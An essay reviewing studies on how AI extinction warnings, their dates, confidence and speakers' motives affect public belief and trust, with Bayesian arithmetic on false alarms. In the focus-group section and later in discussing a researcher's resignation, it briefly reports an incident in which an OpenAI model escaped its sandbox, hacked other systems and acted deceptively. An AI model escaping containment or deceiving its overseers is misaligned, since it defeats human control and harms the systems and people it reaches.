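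Ashkinaze and colleagues built an AI writing tool that asks about a person's circumstances and then helps them write a story about their own life after some event. In a trial on science funding, with 1,007 people, participants spent about six minutes on a story in which they had to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut medical training grants. In a trial on satellite security, with 894 people, participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

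The researchers compared them with two other groups. One read an expert-written text on the same subject, such as the story of a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The other used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the personal story's advantage in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
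|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the risk, against the expert text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling close to the risk, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because opinions on satellite security are less polarised. Part of the gap may also come from the questionnaires, which had two questions about science policy and seven finer-grained ones about satellites. In the science trial, the stories had almost no effect on the attitudes of people who already knew something about the subject. Among those who knew little, the stories improved attitudes by 0.32 compared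 with the expert text and by 0.21 compared with unrelated writing.

A date looks like a weak way of making a danger feel near. Changing "2060" to "2026" brings the danger closer only in time, and it may make the whole danger seem less likely to listeners who find 2026 absurd. A story about a listener's own job or family can make the danger feel closer in several ways at once. Even then, people who feel close to a risk may not support a policy to address it, especially on a subject where people have already taken sides.

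### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often object that they distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

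The catastrophic headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

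Warnings about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence that they distract from those harms comes from the second experiment, in which catastrophic headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the estimate was an increase of 0.11 points. In the first, reading about catastrophe raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points out of 5.

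These results make it hard to argue that a reader who worries about extinction must worry less about bias. Critics often mean, however, that the two topics compete for newspaper space or time at legislative hearings. A survey experiment can't settle that, because its participants can worry about both at once.

Participants also thought catastrophic outcomes were less likely than immediate harms within ten years, but rated the two about equal in impact if they occurred. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to separate a serious harm from the end of civilisation, or people may have pictured something milder than the headlines were meant to convey. Advocates may therefore be wrong to assume that everyone already understands how bad the outcome would be and that only the date needs explaining.

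### The case for talking about jobs and children

Extinction warnings could be a poor way to win support even if they don't crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take extinction risk seriously, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they argue that campaigners will get better regulation by talking instead about harms to jobs, children and relationships. Their paper combines a psychological argument with a message test.

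The argument is that three well-known features of human psychology make extinction warnings less persuasive. Reminders of death make people defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with anything unconnected to their own experience, such as an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues support each point with research from other fields, not experiments on AI warnings. The point about death fits poorly with research on fear appeals. Cancer warnings also remind people of death, yet Bigsby and Albarracín found them more effective than the average fear appeal. The point about exponential growth is plausible, but testing it would require a trial in which only some readers of *AI 2027* got help with the arithmetic.

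Online searches provide some indirect evidence. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the CAIS statement, the open letter calling for a pause and the first international AI safety summit. They rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This fits the idea that concrete harms mobilise people and abstract ones don't. But a single rise in searches isn't enough to tell whether people responded to the concreteness of the harm or to a large, shocking and sudden news story.

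They also raise a counterexample to their own view. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though no full nuclear war had happened. They reply that audiences knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about an unprecedented catastrophe can work once people have seen something that resembles part of it.

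The message test surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It used 18 messages written for the study, three on each of six themes, and a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this for 15 sets. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and a negative score if they pick it as least compelling more often.

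Jobs ranked first, and children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, while inequality, mental health and extinction scored worst. Extinction had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages clearly but can't measure persuasion. Participants had to choose a worst message each time they chose a best one, so some theme would finish first and another last whether all 18 messages were persuasive or none were. The study had no control group that read nothing, and it didn't check whether participants later signed a petition or contacted a representative. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also greatly lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the mental health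 average, which was about zero without it.

Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction did poorly because "diffuse or long-term threats" struggle to capture attention, but their test did not vary dates either, so it did not compare extinction in three years with extinction in thirty. Their focus groups also complicate the recommendation to talk about jobs. People cared a great deal about work but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This may be one reason Menon and Zhang's participants worried more without wanting new policies.

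### Replacing a prediction with an incident

Focus groups in 2026 suggest that campaigners may not have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about everyday harms. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of dial tests, one in late July and one in August. Conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to scripts as they listened.

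The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

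The finding is plausible and fits the explanation of *The Day After*, but it is weak evidence about cause because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the August version, Engagious acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. No group in August heard the old script for comparison. A proper trial would randomly assign people to hear either an expert's prediction or the incident, and keep everything else the same.

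If the finding holds up, it matters for timeline claims. Listeners can check an incident right away, but they have to take a predicted date on trust until it arrives. An advocate who describes an incident also relies less on a forecaster's reputation.

### A survey before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

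The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was the smallest increase it could have shown. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. In the middle of the scale, the midpoints were 30%, 50% and 70%.

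A single person can cause such a jump in the median. Suppose that 44 of the 89 participants start at 60% or higher and the middle person, the 45th, is in the 40–60% range. If one person from that range moves up, the median goes from 50% to 70%, even if the other 88 don't change their answers. In the actual survey, 29 people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before. The mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, is a better summary of the change.

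The audience was also self-selected, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their median estimate of 50% was ten times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results would overstate how persuasive the talk was. The survey therefore can't show how a random group of citizens would react.

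The survey also lacked a control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk. The talk and discussion are the obvious explanation for the shift, since little outside news could have changed anyone's mind within about an hour. But people may also answer differently because they have had time to think, or because they feel they should agree with a speaker they have just applauded. An audience that heard a sceptic of AI risk instead would have been a useful comparison. If its estimates had fallen by six points, this would suggest that people tend to lean towards whoever spoke last. Nobody surveyed the Harvard audience again to see whether the change lasted.

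People who were less familiar with the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average increase of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average increase was three points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, although two people are too few to show a trend. All these groups started from similar estimates, so the difference was not due to newcomers having more room to increase theirs. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject. Warnings about AI may therefore have less effect as they become more common, whatever date they include.

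### Remedies and trust

Some evidence suggests that a believable remedy matters for AI warnings too. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message were the main influences on how risky people thought AI was. Conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important than fear in building support for regulation. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development.

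The contrast between regulation and a pause makes sense, because it is easier to imagine a pause working than a set of rules that someone has to enforce. But researchers can randomly assign which appeal people receive, not how much fear or confidence they then feel, so people who already wanted regulation may have been more inclined to believe that it works.

Participants in Engagious's focus groups had similar doubts about remedies. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives also responded better to specific measures, such as an emergency "kill switch" or mandatory incident reports, than to "more regulation" in general.

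Participants in the July round supported the six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Advocates of those policies may therefore gain little by first trying to convince people of when a catastrophe will happen. Convincing them could matter more for a more drastic policy, such as halting frontier development, which few people would support out of concern about data centres or children's homework.

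No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have varied the date, the severity and the remedy of an AI warning together. Menon and Zhang varied only the date, and Hoes and Gilardi varied only the subject. The extended parallel process model (EPPM) would suggest that a near date helps when a remedy is available and hurts when it isn't, but nobody can say whether this is true of AI warnings without a combined trial.

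Trust has received even less attention. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* found that its American and Dutch participants generally considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels. That finding is about outlets, and a person can trust a newspaper while thinking that the scientist it quotes is a crank. Kestin and Soares asked their audience about the danger but did not ask what they thought of Soares.

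None of these experiments measured trust in a speaker after a predicted date had passed. Most recorded people's reactions within minutes or hours of the warning. A researcher could measure later trust by returning to Menon and Zhang's participants. In March 2024, about 600 of them read that AI able to replace teachers and nurses would arrive in 2026, and in January 2027 they could be asked what they think of the experts who made that forecast.

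## How listeners judge the speaker's confidence and motives

Until the predicted year arrives, listeners mostly have to judge a timeline claim by its speaker. They can easily notice how confident the speaker sounds and what the speaker stands to gain. Confidence mainly affects whether the speaker seems competent, while motive mainly affects whether the speaker seems honest.

### Sounding sure and turning out wrong

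Psychologists have two theories about how listeners judge confident speakers. The confidence heuristic holds that people treat certainty as a sign of knowledge and believe whoever sounds surest. The calibration hypothesis holds that people trust speakers whose confidence matches their accuracy, so sounding sure backfires when the speaker is wrong. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that each theory holds in different circumstances.

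The participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and good guesses improved their chances of winning $100. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The adviser named a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. Some advisers were right five times in a row, and others were wrong all five times. In the second experiment, with 377 people, the researchers also varied whether participants found out how accurate the advice was. The table shows how credible participants found the adviser, with higher scores meaning more credible.

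| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When participants learned nothing about the advisers' accuracy, they followed the confident adviser more closely, moving on average 93% of the way towards that adviser's estimate and 60% towards the cautious one's. When they knew that the adviser had been wrong, they found the cautious adviser more credible than the confident one. The small gap between the confident and cautious advisers who had been right could be due to chance, but the same gap was larger (0.33) and statistically significant in the first experiment, which had 184 participants.

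These scores give a rough idea of when sounding sure helps a speaker. Once the outcome is known, confidence raises a speaker's score by 0.14 points if they were right and lowers it by 0.59 if they were wrong. On average, it therefore helps only speakers with more than an 81% chance of being right (0.59 ÷ 0.73). With the first experiment's scores, the threshold is 65%. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance is far below both thresholds. But this calculation leaves out anything the speaker gains before the predicted date, which may be all that matters to a campaigner who needs a vote this session.

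Some participants had to give up a lottery ticket each time they checked how accurate their adviser was. Confidence made people less likely to check, with 35% of those who had a confident adviser checking at least once, compared with 53% of those who had a cautious one. Checking an AI forecast takes far more effort than giving up a lottery ticket, so a busy legislator's staff may do little to scrutinize a confident forecaster.

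Participants penalized overconfidence more clearly in their ratings of advisers than in their use of advice. In the first experiment, they rated the confident but inaccurate adviser lowest, but how far they followed later advice depended on the adviser's past accuracy and not significantly on past confidence. Listeners may criticize a forecaster for overconfidence and still give his next forecast as much weight as that of someone who made the same mistake less confidently.

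Earlier experiments with courtroom witnesses also found that errors do more damage to the credibility of confident speakers, including two reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the first, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions wrongly said that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but preferred the unsure one when there was. Only about 12 students read each version, but a second experiment with 103 people and two competing witnesses had the same result.

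People also consider whether the speaker had good reason to be sure. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, gave 108 people statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who both identified the same man as a passenger. Initially, 63% believed the confident witness over the unsure one. This share fell to 22% after participants learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong man, then returned to 63% after they read that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. The confident witness's credibility rating also recovered almost to its original level.

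In a companion experiment with 109 people, both witnesses had identified the right man, which raised belief in the confident witness from 65% to 74%. But belief fell to 49% when camera footage showed that the passenger had had his back turned, so neither witness could have seen his face. Speakers also lose trust when they are right by luck. A forecaster who publishes the reasoning behind a date may therefore keep some credibility after a mistake if the reasoning was sound, although few forecasters will have as good an excuse as a witness who confused identical twins.

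How much trust a speaker loses after being wrong also depends on why people believed them. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) treats confidence as a kind of pledge, since a speaker who sounds sure accepts a bigger loss of reputation if the message is false. In the experiments, people given the same advice by two speakers tended to follow the confident one, then trusted that speaker less than the other when the advice proved bad. Speakers lost less trust over bad advice when people had followed them for their competence instead. A forecaster with a good record would therefore probably lose less trust after an error than a newcomer who won attention by sounding certain.

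This penalty depends on whether listeners can show that the speaker was overconfident. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their confidence with people who conveyed it through their manner. When both did badly, participants turned against those who had stated their confidence but still preferred those with a confident manner to cautious people. A confident manner hurt only when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. A chief executive who gravely tells a hearing that "everything is about to change" can therefore deny having predicted anything. Publishing a date and a probability is more useful and honest, but it leaves a forecaster unable to deny the prediction.

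### Vague hedges and stated probabilities

A speaker who wants to avoid overconfidence can say "I'm not sure", give a range of years or state a probability. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". They did not think less of advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, people more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, they disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

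A follow-up by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, used 12 studies with 17,615 people to test whether people act on such advice. Most participants predicted the results of upcoming sports matches for money. They then saw an adviser's best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, the people who saw a range followed the advice more, though not always significantly so. It made no difference whether the range had a 75% or 95% chance of containing the result, or whether people knew the adviser's record.

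One likely reason is that people whose own guess fell outside the range realised their guess was implausible. Giving a range could therefore help a forecaster whose audience thinks advanced AI is a century away. But in most of these studies the advice came from a statistical model, and people may accept uncertainty from a model more readily than from a campaigner who wants something from them.

Uncertainty about present facts also does less harm to trust when it is expressed as a numerical range than when it is expressed in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of jobless people in Britain at 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000,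 and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, the verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range had no significant effect on either. In a second experiment, the verbal hedge again lowered trust in the number, but not in the source.

Other trials found that ranges do lower trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that people in one study trusted scientists less when the scientists gave a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. A forecast of deaths is closer to an AI warning than unemployment figures are, because it concerns the future and people's lives. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports that, in trials about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19, adding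 a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians. The effect on Americans was smaller and not statistically significant.

People in the same audience can interpret a range in opposite ways. In research reviewed by *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a speaker seem more honest but less able. How much confidence to express may depend partly on the audience, since *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who think reflectively consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones.

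None of these trials used a range as wide as those in AI forecasting. The range for British unemployment ran about 5% either side of the estimate, while Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range covered more than 20 years. Listeners may take a range that wide to mean "not sure", the phrase they disliked. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports that people sometimes prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. A speaker could avoid most of this problem by giving the probability for one period that matters to the listener, such as "a 20% chance before the next election".

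Disagreement between experts is harder to deal with. In a study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people trusted scientists less after reading that researchers disagreed about whether red meat causes cancer. AI forecasters disagree by decades, so a listener who hears several careful forecasts may trust all of them less. A joint statement would not help with everyone. Another study found that greater expert agreement increased support for policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion.

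The speaker's interests can also affect how people judge uncertainty. In a trial about an acne drug's side effects, giving a range instead of a single figure generally made the source less credible. A local clinician who gave a fairly narrow range didn't lose credibility, but a pharmaceutical company did. Companies that warn about their own AI products may face the same suspicion.

### What might the speaker gain?

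Critics have suggested several ways in which speakers could benefit from alarm about AI, the best known being that it advertises the product. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that alarmism "might even become a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that can destroy civilisation must be powerful. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), Wennerberg quotes the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes what companies sell and plays down ordinary harms.

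Ball thinks that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic out of worry and that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, spoke in good faith. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that companies have exploited the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. This charge is more plausible than one of deliberate fraud but harder to test, because if sincere warnings can work as advertising, evidence that the speakers are sincere doesn't refute it.

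Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused forecasters of seeking money and influence in a 2019 blog post called *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor argued that projects to build advanced AI or make it safe seem more valuable if such AI is coming soon, so people who need funding have a reason to shorten their timelines. One of the post's examples was Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years and later won a great deal of European funding for the Human Brain Project. Taylor was especially suspicious of organisations that said AGI was close but that they had to keep some of their reasons secret, because nobody could check such a claim.

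Unlike the advertising charge, this one also applies to nonprofits, which have no product to sell but need donors. It gives listeners a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show that a forecast is wrong. People also have motives for predicting slow progress. For instance, a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if legislators think the danger is decades away. If self-interest distorted company leaders' forecasts, they should have expected progress sooner than it came, and by Todd's scoring they did, but only slightly.

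A third accusation concerns competition. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) says in its title that Dario Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Strict rules could hurt small rivals more than a company that can afford a large compliance department. This makes it hard to interpret Amodei's calls for governments to vet the most advanced models before release, which set him apart from the rest of the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An admirer would see a chief executive asking for limits on his own company, but a critic could reply that the limits would protect its lead.

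Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a different complaint in a letter to Amodei on October 5, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected share sale. In the letter, quoted in *Senator Bernie Moreno accuses Anthropic's Amodei of 'alarmist' AI talk* (Stan, 2026), Moreno wrote that he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. He wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. His evidence of alarmism included Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He also objected that this "panic-inducing commentary" didn't tell Americans how AI could defend them against the threats it described.

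Moreno's complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that talk of extinction is advertising. Amodei's warnings conflict with his fundraising only if they put investors off, which would make them poor advertising. They could attract some investors and deter others, but a critic who makes both accusations should explain which effect is stronger.

The letter identifies a real tension between Anthropic's warnings about AI and its fundraising. Anthropic has long argued that other companies would build advanced AI anyway and that the world is safer if one of the leading developers is cautious. Someone who believes this can consistently warn about AI while raising money to build it. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell from the company's words alone whether its leaders believe it. But if Amodei hid his view of the danger in order to sell shares, he would be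 less honest and investors would have better grounds for complaint.

Warnings against a speaker's own interest are easier to believe. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that after Coxon's resignation, David Sacks, chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic's share sale must be paused until someone could investigate the claims. The warnings had exposed the company to a possible delay in a very large sale. This is evidence that the warnings weren't simply marketing, though it is weaker for Coxon, who had already left, than for Hubinger, who still worked there. They could still have been marketing that backfired.

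A simpler reason listeners may doubt speakers is that they sound too calm. Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince others of it. In November 2026 the researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg complains that he did so in a long post full of dry qualifications. Most people who believed such a thing would be frantic, so a calm tone suggests that the speaker doesn't mean it. If this is right, the measured language that makes a forecaster seem competent could also make the forecaster seem insincere. Wennerberg offers an observation rather than experimental evidence, but the idea would be easy to test by having an actor read the same forecast calmly and in distress.

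### What a sacrifice can prove

Wennerberg contrasts the researchers with members of the protest group Stop AI, some of whom were arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. He writes that nobody would accuse the protesters of not believing what they say, whatever people think of their judgement. Getting arrested is a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because someone who didn't believe the claim would be unlikely to accept the consequences. Talk is a weak signal because an insincere person can produce it as easily as a sincere one.

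Giving up money works in the same way. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which Fortune (2026) argues protects him from the charge that he hoped to make millions from the share sale while telling others to stop. An example with invented numbers shows why such a sacrifice is persuasive. Suppose a listener thinks an employee who warns about AI is equally likely to be sincere or seeking attention. If 10% of sincere employees would give up their shares, but only 1% of attention-seekers would, learning that the employee did so should raise the listener's estimate that the employee is sincere from 50% to about 91% (10 ÷ 11).

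A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would refuse to make it. Giving up nearly worthless shares proves little, and so does resigning with a better job waiting. Publicity can also make up for part of the loss. LEVYNA, a research group at Masaryk University in Brno, studied costly signals of commitment to a group in three experiments with more than 2,200 people. When participants had to decide quickly, expensive signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly. However, these experiments concerned willingness to cooperate, and a person can sincerely hold a false belief.

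A listener who is certain that an employee is sincere may still learn little about the danger. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. If the employee would be twice as likely to become convinced of a real danger as of an imaginary one, the listener should raise that estimate to 33%. But if the company recruits people who already worry about AI, the employee might have become convinced whether or not the danger was real. In that case the listener should stay at 20%, no matter how many shares the employee gave up. A second resignation adds little evidence if both people formed their views from the same books and conversations.

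A departing employee's evidence can be worth more than the sacrifice of leaving. Ball says that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked other systems. Ball objects that this took no inside knowledge, because anyone could have read about it. The incident is still evidence of danger, but Coxon's time at two AI companies adds nothing to it. An unpublished test result or an internal memo about ignored safeguards would give the public new evidence that others could check.

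### Building AI and predicting its effects

Many listeners defer to people who build AI because they assume those people know best. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored the experts' warnings would be a "moron", and pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. Ball rejects this deference. The subtitle of his September article says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

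On recent AI progress, Ball's view is hard to defend, since company leaders did best in Todd's scoring. This is unsurprising, because people inside a company may see how well an unreleased model performs months before anyone else. That is a good reason to listen to their predictions of what AI will be able to do next year.

Forecasting the effects of AI takes knowledge beyond computer science. Ball says drug developers stare into the distance when they hear the prediction by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Hassabis knows more than they do about what AI can discover but less about clinical trials. A forecast of catastrophe likewise depends on questions that AI designers have no special training in, such as how quickly a government would notice an attack and whether an army would hand its weapons over to software.

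The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most of whom have no AI to sell, gave a higher probability than the AI experts did to a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050. This makes it hard to blame fear of AI disasters on commercial motives. But the question included disasters far smaller than extinction, so listeners can't treat the answer as an estimate of extinction risk.

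Nobody has a record of successfully forecasting human extinction, so the credibility of Hubinger's "more than 10%" estimate depends entirely on the reasoning behind it. Ball complains that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at the number. The *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire replied "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton told her that the estimate was "not unreasonable".

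## What a missed date does to trust

Once a predicted date has passed, listeners can check the claim itself instead of relying on the speaker's confidence and apparent motives. If nothing has happened, the warning was a false alarm. The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to later warnings caused by earlier false alarms. Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much trust a speaker should lose. Researchers have measured how people actually respond, though mostly to weather warnings.

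### How much trust a speaker should lose

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a forecaster is reliable, meaning that the forecaster states the true chance of an event, and a 40% chance that the forecaster states ten times the true chance. The forecaster now announces a 50% chance that AI will cause a disaster by the end of 2027.

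If the forecaster is reliable, there is a 50% chance that 2027 ends without a disaster. If the forecaster exaggerates, the true chance of a disaster is only 5%, so there is a 95% chance that nothing happens. The listener multiplies these figures by the initial 60% and 40%:

reliable and no disaster: 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30

exaggerating and no disaster: 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38

If the year passes without the disaster, trust should fall from 60% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.38), or about 44%. If the disaster happens, trust should rise to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%, where 0.30 is 0.6 × 0.50 and 0.02 is 0.4 × 0.05. The table repeats the calculation for other claims.

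| Stated chance | True chance if the forecaster exaggerates | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 58% | 94% |
| 20% | 2% | 55% | 94% |
| 50% | 5% | 44% | 94% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 8% | 94% |

A missed 10% claim barely reduces trust in the forecaster, because the listener expected a quiet year whether or not the forecaster was reliable. A missed 95% claim destroys trust, because a reliable forecaster would miss only one such claim in 20. The last column is the same in every row because the event is always ten times as likely if the forecaster is reliable.

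A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance should lose only five percentage points of trust when 2027 passes. But if a headline shortens the forecast to "AI expert says 2027" and a reader takes that as near certainty, the reader's trust will fall to 8%, with most of the loss caused by the headline.

The listener's initial trust also matters a great deal. If an event given a 50% chance doesn't happen by the predicted date, someone who began with 90% trust should still have 83%, while someone who began with 20% should have only 12%. The suspected size of the exaggeration matters much less: trust after the same miss is 44% if the listener suspects a tenfold exaggeration and 43% if they suspect a hundredfold one.

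The calculation simplifies by assuming that there are only two kinds of forecaster, and that the listener learns nothing from the size of the claim about which kind is speaking. In reality, someone who finds a 95% claim absurd will lose trust on hearing it, long before the date. The calculation also assumes that everyone can tell whether the event happened, and that the warning didn't change the event's chances, for example by persuading a government to halt AI development.

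### Why sound warnings are usually false alarms

Someone who hears a warning has to decide whether to take a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs C, and going without it means losing L if the event happens. If p is the probability of the event, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If a loss would be 20 times the cost of the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking once the chance of the loss reaches 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A forecaster who warns people at exactly that chance gives sound advice but will be wrong, on average, 19 times out of 20. At a 10% chance, people who heed ten warnings pay for ten precautions and avoid, on average, one loss equal to the cost of 20, so they come out well ahead despite nine false alarms.

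The forecaster may look even worse because an audience can easily see a run of false alarms and no hits. If 20 independent warnings each have a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 36% chance that none will.

Lost trust changes what a listener should do when it pushes their estimate of the risk below the threshold. Suppose the forecaster in the example now claims a 10% chance of disaster. At 60% trust, the listener should put the chance at 6.4% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%), which is above the 5% threshold. After a missed 95% claim, the listener should put it at 1.7% and skip the precaution. If the missed claim had been 10%, the estimate would be 6.2%, and the precaution would still be worthwhile.

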